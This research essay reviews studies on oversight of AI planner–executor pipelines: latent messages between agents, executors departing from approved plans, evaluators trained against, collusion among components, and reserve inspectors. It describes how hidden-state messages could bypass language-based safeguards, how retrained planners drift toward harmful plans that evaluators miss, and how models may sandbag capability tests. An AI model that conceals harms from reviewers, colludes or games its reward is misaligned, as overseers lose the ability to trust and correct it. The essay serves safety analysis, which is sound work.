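*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a sender plans a task and an actor carries it out. Most of the tests used ALFWorld, a simulated home where agents do household chores. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the plan, the sender's final layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which the model predicts the token. The actor receives these hidden states instead of the text. The paper cites estimates that a token carries about 15 bits of information and that a hidden state can carry about 40,000.

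The actor did not automatically use the message. Training had to reward it for making different predictions when the correct message was swapped for one from another task. Even with this reward, it showed no sign of telling the two messages apart for about the first 2,000 training steps. Without the reward, it succeeded on 58.8 per cent of familiar types of task, compared with 70.5 per cent for the full method. An actor that can see the task may therefore learn to ignore its plan. Training also kept the actor's predictions close to those the written plan would produce, which gives the hidden message some connection to readable text.

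Hidden states gave only a small gain over text. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on written plans succeeded on 67.1 per cent of familiar tasks, 3.4 points below the actor that received hidden states. On unfamiliar tasks the gap was half a point. On a set of mathematics problems, written plans scored higher overall (38.4 per cent against 36.9), and hidden states were ahead only on the hardest problems.

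The actor succeeded on 62.1 per cent of familiar tasks with no message, 64.3 per cent with the written plan, and 70.5 per cent with the hidden states from that same plan. The actor may have done better with hidden states because it had trained on that kind of message. But the result is also consistent with the hidden states containing information that the written plan lacked, which a person reading the plan would have missed.

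With full-length messages, the sender still writes a plan that a person could read. Du and colleagues also trained a model to compress the message to as few as eight hidden states through latent reasoning. Generating the message then took 0.20 seconds instead of 9.19, but the system never produced a readable plan. Success on familiar tasks fell to 66.4 per cent, slightly below that of the model fine-tuned on written plans. By the estimates above, eight hidden states could hold as much information as about 21,000 tokens, although there is no evidence that the actor used more than a little of it.

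Speed therefore seems a stronger reason than accuracy for developers to give up written plans. Du and colleagues acknowledge that hidden messages make it harder to monitor systems and analyze failures, and could in theory bypass language-based safeguards.

### What text teams leave out

Cost also affects what teams write to one another. Each agent has to process the messages that earlier agents left in the shared history, so long messages become expensive. Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *What Should Agents Say?*, compared five ways of handing work on:

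- Full content passes on everything the agent wrote, including its reasoning.
- Concise generation turns off the model's long reasoning, so there is much less to pass on.
- Conclusion only passes on the final part of the output.
- Brief summary has the agent write a short account of its turn.
- Artifact only passes on the work product, such as a plan or critique, with no explanation around it.

Of the five methods for passing messages between agents, only full content forwards the reasoning, and it was rarely the best choice. In a pipeline with a planner, critic, refiner and solver, it used the most tokens at every model size and was clearly less accurate than the best alternatives. No other method was best everywhere. Concise generation worked well when two agents had to combine evidence, but badly in the pipeline, where the early agents have to produce useful plans and critiques. Passing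 on only conclusions worked fairly well in the pipeline but badly when the agents had to share evidence.

Huang and colleagues then designed a format with three fields: the action taken or needed next, the evidence behind it, and the result. Agents can still reason at any length, but the shared history leaves out their reasoning. In the pipeline, Qwen3-8B averaged 69.5 per cent accuracy with this format, compared with 61.1 per cent for a team that kept its full conversation, and used about 10 per cent fewer tokens. In SWE-agent, a system that lets a language model repair software, the format halved the number of input tokens, but the system solved 121 of 500 problems, down from 128.

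The format helps reviewers because a short statement of an action and its evidence is easier to check than pages of deliberation. Developers could still store the private reasoning for a monitor, even if the next agent never receives it. But if they discard it to save space, reviewers will have only text that one agent wrote for another. In experiments on single models, such text revealed less than reasoning did. This comparison does not show how the three fields would change under reward, because its models were not trained on the handoff.

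### Changing the plan and watching the action

Reviewing a plan prevents harm only if the executor also skips the steps that the reviewer removes. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this directly in *From Plan to Action*, which examines 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four language models. SWE-agent's standard instructions contain a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers removed, added or reordered phases and recorded what each model did.

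When the researchers removed the reproduction phase from the plan, two of the models, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, still often reproduced bugs, though less consistently than with no plan at all. When reproduction was moved after patching, Devstral-small still did it first. The researchers also found traces of validation after removing the validation phase.

The two DeepSeek models almost never did anything outside the shortened plan. But they also tended to skip reproduction when they had no plan, so their behaviour is weak evidence that they were following instructions. The standard plan has the same problem, because GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small carried out much of it without being given it. Plans and actions can match simply because both reflect the same habit, so experiments need to change the plan.

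The study's overall compliance score can hide the deviations that matter most for safety. It is the geometric mean of three parts:

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

PPC is the share of planned phases the agent carried out, and POC is the share it carried out in the right order. PPF falls when the agent adds phases from outside the plan. An agent that skips reproduction and validation under the standard plan scores 0.5 on PPC, 0.5 on POC and 1 on PPF, for an overall score of 0.63. If a reviewer removes reproduction from the plan, an agent that reproduces the bug anyway but completes every remaining phase still scores 1, 1 and 0.75, or 0.91 overall.

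Reproducing a bug is harmless, and the plan omitted that phase without forbidding it. An explicit ban might have worked better. The plans also came from people rather than from another model. Still, the experiment shows that an executor can keep doing what it learned in training after the plan changes. If a manager deletes "cancel overdue orders" from a plan, an executor used to cancelling them may continue to do so.

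Some of the deviation may come from forgetting the plan. Repeating the standard plan every five steps made DeepSeek-V3 follow it more closely and helped all four models solve more problems. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) looks for the plan's influence inside the model by comparing its hidden states when the same actions are replayed with and without the plan in the conversation. Removing the plan also shortens the conversation and shifts the position of every later word, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the plan's content. The researchers recommend controls such as filler of the same length, shuffled plans and paraphrases.

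### Plans that agents write for themselves

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three language models each write a plan for a task, then act one step at a time with the plan in view. A program checked whether the agent carried out, in the declared order, every step the program could score. It allowed extra actions in between. The ranges below cover the three models.

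| Tasks | All plans followed | Plans of 4–5 steps followed | Plans of 6–7 steps followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% |
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% |

The test counts one missing step as failure and ignores extra actions, which might be the ones a safety reviewer cares about. The measurements are also rough. On a sample of household tasks, the program's agreement with two human annotators was only 0.31 and 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The humans agreed with each other at 0.35, so even people who had seen the whole run often disagreed about whether the agent had followed its plan.

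Oota and colleagues also tried executors that enforce the plan's structure. One splits a task into subgoals and hands them out in order, much as Drexler proposes to give executors bounded tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 84 per cent of household tasks this way, compared with 48 per cent when it was only shown the plan. Even with the order enforced, the system finished the whole plan in only 37 per cent of tasks. The plans averaged 13.1 steps, of which it completed 10.4.

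The most successful executor for that model, at 92 per cent, would be a poor fit for advance review because it carries out several candidate plans before a judge picks the best result. This is possible in a simulated home, but it cannot prevent an irreversible action. Another executor can revise the rest of its plan after each step, so it may finish with a plan that nobody approved.

A language model rated the household plans from 0 to 3, but its ratings barely predicted whether a plan would work. The correlation between ratings and success never exceeded 0.181, which would explain about 3 per cent of the variation. Many average ratings were above 2.7, which left little room for good plans to stand out. A better evaluator might give more predictive ratings, but these would have been a poor basis for choosing between plans.

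None of these experiments trained a planner to satisfy an evaluator and then measured whether its plans still predicted what an executor did. The drift experiments trained the messages for task success, with no evaluator judging them. Liu and colleagues used plans written by people. Oota and colleagues did no training, but their results provide a starting point for such an experiment. On three of the four sets of tasks, agents departed from their own plans more than half the time before anyone had rewarded them for making a plan look good.

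## How far results about one model's reasoning carry over to a pipeline

Without a direct experiment on a planner and its evaluator, the best evidence comes from systems that partly resemble such a pipeline. How much of that evidence applies depends on how developers build the pipeline.

| Feature | One reasoning model | Pipeline | Consequence for the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the next step need the text? | On hard tasks, usually | Only if the executor can't manage without the plan | A capable executor weakens the guarantee |
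| Do the parts share parameters? | Yes | Optional | Separate models avoid one kind of spillover |
| Do the parts train together? | Yes | Optional | A shared score can produce private codes |
| Who scores the text? | Ideally nobody | Evaluators and people judge every plan | Approval easily becomes a training signal |
| Can the action depart from the text? | Yes | Yes, unless software prevents it | Someone has to check the execution too |
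| Do evaluations earn rewards? | Rarely | Probably, if evaluators compete | Existing experiments hardly cover this risk |

### Whether the executor needs the plan

Written reasoning is most trustworthy when a model needs it to complete the task. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) builds a two-part safety argument on this. Developers first show that the model can't complete a dangerous task without writing out its reasoning, and then that a monitor would catch the dangerous reasoning if the model wrote it. The rest of the reasoning doesn't have to be faithful, so a model may skip harmless steps or add irrelevant ones without weakening the argument.

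The same test for a pipeline would involve removing the plan and checking whether the executor could still do the harm. If an executor is asked to reduce late deliveries and has full access to the order database, it could work out that cancelling overdue orders improves the figures, so a plan that doesn't mention cancellations offers little reassurance. An executor that receives only a list of 40 customers to phone, and has access only to a telephone, can't cancel anything. Drexler's bounded tasks therefore limit the damage from mistakes and also make the plan more necessary for doing harm.

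Schulz warns that such tests can overestimate or underestimate what a model can do without its chain of thought. The model may use its answer as a scratchpad, or it may perform badly on purpose. An executor without a plan can likewise write its own, but a test of a pipeline should allow this, because the executor will be able to do the same when the pipeline is in use. Coding agents would probably fail the test, since those that Liu and colleagues studied fell back on trained habits when they had no plan.

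### Shared parameters, shared training and approval

A reasoning model uses one set of parameters for both its reasoning and its actions. A pipeline can use several sets, though Drexler doesn't require this. Using separate models prevents spillover through shared parameters, but spillover can still occur because one text influences the next.

It is less clear whether the evaluator should run on the same model as the planner. Sharing a model would help it decode any private code in the plans, as Anwar and colleagues showed for monitors, but the evaluator would probably also share the planner's blind spots and accept the same bad justifications.

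Joint training probably matters more than the number of models. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, a single faulty reward was enough to make the reasoning a poor guide to the output. A planner and executor that both learn from the delivery figures face much the same risk, and joint training also exposes them to leakage. These results apply much less to a planner and executor that developers train separately.

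Plans in a pipeline are under more pressure to win approval from the start than a single model's reasoning is. Developers of reasoning models try to keep graders from seeing the reasoning, and the product works whether or not anyone likes that text. A plan, however, has to be approved before it can be carried out. After a year of reviews, the company running the pipeline will have thousands of plans labelled "accepted" or "rejected", which is the data it would need to train a planner whose plans reviewers like better.

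Executors can depart from a plan much as a model can depart from its reasoning, and they do so more often as plans get longer. Oota and colleagues tested agents on household chores, website tasks from Mind2Web and software repairs. The agents carried out every step in order in at most 11 per cent of plans with more than ten steps. On WebArena's website tasks, the best model did so for about a third of plans that long. These figures are rough because few plans had that many steps, but a plan for building a factory would have far more.

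Competing evaluators can change during training, whereas the monitor in the single-model experiments usually stayed the same while the model changed. If the winning evaluator is the one whose advice people follow, evaluators will learn to be persuasive. Rewarding warnings that come true seems better, but a rejected plan never runs, so nobody finds out whether the warning was right. An evaluator could then object to anything doubtful with little risk of being proved wrong. The evaluations are also visible intermediate outputs, so training can make them less informative in the same ways as plans.

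### The case for separate components

Drexler's main argument for separation is that it makes cooperation against people hard to arrange. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints an analysis from his earlier technical report on AI services, which lists conditions that disrupt collusion:

- Many components would have to take part.
- The collusion fails unless every one of them does.
- The components have different histories and opposed objectives.
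- Information flows only through limited channels.
- Each decision stands alone, and components see little of what the others do.
- The components don't share knowledge of the circumstances that matter for strategy.

Drexler argues that developers would want most of these conditions anyway, because several planners produce better proposals than one, varied critics find more faults, and a model that stays fixed over many problems gives more consistent results. A reasoning model that writes and acts on its own text offers none of this protection.

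*Role Architectures* also recommends keeping tasks bounded, by running a model in episodes that each start from the same state, with no memory of earlier ones, and by keeping the stakes of any single proposal or action low. The system then only has to be right most of the time. Drexler expects the extra roles to be cheap, but a reader of his original essay guessed that the cross-checking would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware, which a company might accept if one bad decision could bankrupt it.

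He also points out that most of a planner's proposals go unused, but discarding plans improves safety only when the evaluators can tell harmful plans from sound ones. If a manager picks one proposal in ten without noticing which are harmful, nine out of ten harmful plans will be discarded, but so will nine out of ten sound ones. The share of harmful plans among those that go ahead stays the same.

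Separation should be most useful against private codes. An executor trained separately from the planner would have no reason to interpret "resolve outstanding orders" as an instruction to cancel them. It would more likely follow up with the supplier or request clarification, so the vague plan would be inconvenient rather than dangerous.

### What a very capable component could undo

Critics reply that dividing the work only moves the problem into the components. They argue that designing a factory or a drug takes a lot of understanding, so either the components are too weak for the job or at least one of them, most likely the planner, is capable enough to be dangerous. *The Open Agency Model* states that dividing the labour does not divide the competence. Drexler relies on limits to what each component may do and on the difficulty of coordinating with the others, not on the components being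 weak.

That answers the worry about a planner that needs accomplices, but a planner can also do harm without them. For example, it might recommend a cheaper courier and describe every step honestly, but not mention that the contract would let the courier sell customers' addresses. By following the plan exactly, the executors would cause harm that the evaluators didn't foresee, without any coded messages or collusion. The remedy is an evaluator about as good as the planner at predicting consequences, but people may not be able to tell whether they have one.

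Skeptics also doubt that very capable components would need to exchange messages to collude. If 20 systems would all do better by keeping quiet, each might predict that the others will keep quiet too. Drexler answers that one honest critic may be enough to break the arrangement. This is more reassuring if the critics differ from one another. If each of 20 critics independently had a 10 per cent chance of reporting a hidden fault, all 20 would stay silent about 12 per cent of the time. If they were copies of one model and always reached the same verdict, they would all stay silent 90 per cent of the time. Current language models learn from much of the same text, and some learn from one another's output, so developers can't assume that different models are independent.

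Approval can make plans less informative even if no component tries to deceive, though both sides of this argument focus mostly on components that do.

### An illustrative batch of 1,000 plans

In an invented example, a planner writes 1,000 plans, of which 900 are sound, 80 are harmful and describe the harm, and 20 are harmful but don't describe it. The evaluator rejects 95 per cent of the harmful plans that describe the harm, 10 per cent of those that don't, and none of the sound plans. It therefore rejects 76 of the first group and two of the second, or 78 per cent of all the harmful plans. Of the 922 plans it accepts, 22 are harmful, so the harmful share falls from 10 per cent of the plans written to 2.4 per cent of those accepted.

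The company can now discard the rejected plans and leave the planner unchanged, or it can retrain the planner to write plans like the accepted ones.

| Plans | Sound | Openly harmful | Silently harmful | Harmful share | Harmful plans caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 900 | 80 | 20 | 10% | 78% |
| Accepted from first batch | 900 | 4 | 18 | 2.4% | – |
| Next batch, planner unchanged | 900 | 80 | 20 | 10% | 78% |
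| Next batch, planner retrained | 976 | 4 | 20 | 2.4% | 25% |

The retrained planner's catch rate is low because most of its remaining harmful plans are silent. There are 18 silent plans for every four open ones. Of those 22, the evaluator catches 0.95 × 4 + 0.10 × 18 = 5.6, or about 25 per cent. Another round of retraining would reduce the catch rate to about 11 per cent.

Retraining still makes the plans better on average. The evaluator now lets through about 18 harmful plans per batch instead of 22. But it has become a poor measure of harm. Rejections fall by 92 per cent, from 78 to six, while harmful plans fall by 76 per cent and silently harmful ones barely fall, so a manager who judges progress by the number of rejections will be too optimistic.

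The benefit also depends on the assumption that retraining only copies the mix of accepted plans. Retraining might also teach the planner to describe harmful plans in silent form. Suppose that 73 of the 80 openly harmful plans became sound and the other seven became silent. The evaluator would then accept 24 harmful plans out of about 997, or slightly more than 2.4 per cent. The company would be worse off than if it had just discarded the rejected plans, even though fewer than one in ten of the openly harmful plans had become silent.

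No component in the example needs to intend concealment. The planner may write "resolve outstanding orders" because business documents are full of such phrases. The evaluator catches fewer of those plans, so they make up a larger share of the harmful examples that the planner learns from. *Role Architectures* concedes that selection for appealing results works "even without intent or planning". This weakens the argument that the risk of replacement keeps components honest, because that risk can deter only components that deceive on purpose.

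Drexler's list includes the remedy, which is to keep a model fixed from one problem to the next so that it can't learn from having its plans rejected. But a company that replaces planners whose plans are rejected still changes which planners are in use.

### Discarding plans and discarding planners

Sometimes the planner itself will be too faulty to keep. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) argues that developers should then discard it and start again instead of training it to pass a test for misalignment. In MacDermott's example, 90 per cent of the methods a developer might try produce a misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims differ from those intended. The test passes 90 per cent of the aligned AIs and 10 per cent of the misaligned ones. Out of 100 attempts, nine aligned and nine misaligned AIs pass, so an AI that passes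 has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned.

If the developer instead penalises failure during training, MacDermott expects the chance to stay at about 10 per cent, because he assumes that a misaligned AI needs only a small change to pass. He compares this to looking for a French speaker. Someone who stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence will probably find one, but a poster offering a million pounds for the translation will attract people who have looked it up.

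The figure of 50 per cent holds only if each new attempt ignores earlier test results. MacDermott acknowledges that developers usually use those results to decide what to try next, but says this distorts a test much less in practice than training on it does. The method is also expensive, because only 18 of the 100 attempts pass and the developer would train between five and six AIs for each one that passes. With a weaker test and fewer good methods, the gain is very small. If 1 per cent of AIs are aligned and those are only twice as likely to pass as the others, passing raises the chance that an AI is aligned from 1 to about 2 per cent.

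A reader added that the attempts may not be independent, because alignment could be easy enough that most methods work or hard enough that none do. Planners may not be independent either. If they all learn their stock phrases from the same business documents, a replacement will write silent plans about as often as the planner before it. Repeating a test on a planner that has already passed it also adds little information.

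### Keeping verdicts out of the planner's training

A plan should stay informative if the inspector's verdict never changes the planner that wrote it. This takes little extra computing in the illustrative batch, where the company needs 1,000 proposals to get 922 accepted plans, about 8 per cent more than if every plan passed. Reviewing the rejected plans also takes time.

The harder problem is having to keep a planner with known faults. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* points out that this may be unsafe and reveals little more. A company can partly avoid the problem by using a rejected plan to find the cause of the fault. If the delivery planner keeps proposing cancellations because they improve its score, the company can count cancelled orders as late. This corrects the reward for results without rewarding the planner for sounding better.

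Keeping the evaluator's verdict out of the planner's training is also hard, because a rejected plan never produces a result. If the training code records the missing result as a score of zero, the planner learns from approvals even though its developers believe they reward only results. They could leave out rejected plans and compare accepted ones only with each other. But if cancellations improve the delivery figures, the 18 silent plans that the evaluator accepted can still earn high scores, while the 76 open plans that it rejected can't. It would be safer to train the planner in a simulation where every plan runs and no inspector intervenes. A shortcut might still raise a plan's score, but by the same amount whether or not the plan mentioned it. This might be practical for deliveries, but probably not for developing a drug.

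Developers would also have to check that no verdict accidentally feeds into the optimization. Redwood Research warns that there are many ways to put pressure on properties developers meant to hold out, which can make their evaluations badly misleading.

### Training the planner and executor apart

Training a planner and executor separately removes their incentive to develop their own meanings, though it made some of the concept models less accurate. A language-model pipeline would also need people to confirm the meaning of the plans that the executor learns from. Checking 10,000 plans at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours.

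Choosing between whole pipelines could undo the separation between planner and executor. Suppose a company trains 20 planners and 20 executors separately, tries them in pairs and keeps the pair with the best delivery figures. A pair has an advantage if it shares a misunderstanding that improves those figures, such as reading "resolve" as "cancel". To avoid this, the company would have to choose the planner and the executor on separate tests, and accept that the two may not work especially well together.

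Written plans also have to remain the only channel between the two models. Latent messages would be faster, but separately trained models have no shared way to read them, and training the models to develop one would bring back much of the problem.

### Inspectors that nobody trains against

Developers will probably train on some judgments of plans regardless of the risks, so they need to keep others out of training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests, based on a few results, that training against a strong and varied enough set of signals may be safe. A reply to MacDermott, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that the signals left out of training determine how well developers can measure alignment and how much retraining will cost.

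A reserve inspector helps most when it misses different plans from the first evaluator. In the illustrative batch, the first evaluator misses 22 of the 100 harmful plans. If the inspector also caught 78 per cent and its mistakes were unrelated to the evaluator's, only about five plans would get past both. If it shared the evaluator's weakness on silent plans, about 16 would. An inspector that caught just half of all harmful plans, but caught silent ones as often as open ones, would leave 11, so it would be a better choice than the one with the shared weakness.

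An inspector like that would probably need more information than the plan's text. It might run the plan in a simulation or compare the executor's records with the plan. In Zhou and Tao's experiments, hidden tests provided this information when the monitor's scores were no longer informative. These checks take more work than reading the plan, and some come too late to stop an irreversible action.

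Reserve inspectors also become less useful with repeated use. If developers revise the planner each time the reserve inspector flags a problem, and stop when it no longer does, they are slowly optimizing against it. They could limit this by using the inspector on only a small sample, withholding its individual verdicts from the people who train the planner, and replacing it from time to time, but these measures hold back information that would help those people do their work.

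### Confining executors to the plan

Approving a plan does little good if the executor doesn't follow it. One remedy is to train the executor to follow plans. *PilotRL* (2025), a reinforcement learning method for language-model agents, has a language model rate how closely the agent followed a global plan on a scale from 0 to 2, with 2 points for strict adherence and 1 for partial adherence. If a plan suggests several tools, an agent can earn 1 point by using only one of them, as long as this doesn't contradict the overall guidance. An executor that skipped a safety check might therefore still earn 1 point. The score also rewards the executor for looking obedient to the judge, so the judge shouldn't be the only check on whether the plan was followed.

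Software can enforce a plan more reliably and may even improve the results. Oota and colleagues raised the share of software problems solved from 36 to 44 per cent by using executors that imposed the plan's structure. But under strict review, each change to the plan would need new approval, so an executor that could otherwise have adapted in seconds might have to wait hours.

Confinement also makes the quality of the plan more important. Liu and colleagues found that coding agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan, and that adding relevant steps early on could also lower their performance if the steps didn't fit the way the model normally worked. An executor that has to follow a bad plan can't correct it. A company that confines its executors would have to put more into planning, or stop the work whenever conditions differed from the plan.

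An executor that always follows its plan still has to interpret a vague one. Restricting the executor's permissions can rule out some interpretations. For example, an executor without access to the function that cancels orders can't cancel them, however it interprets "resolve outstanding orders". But someone has to set those permissions for each task, and the executor then can't cancel an order even when a customer asks it to.
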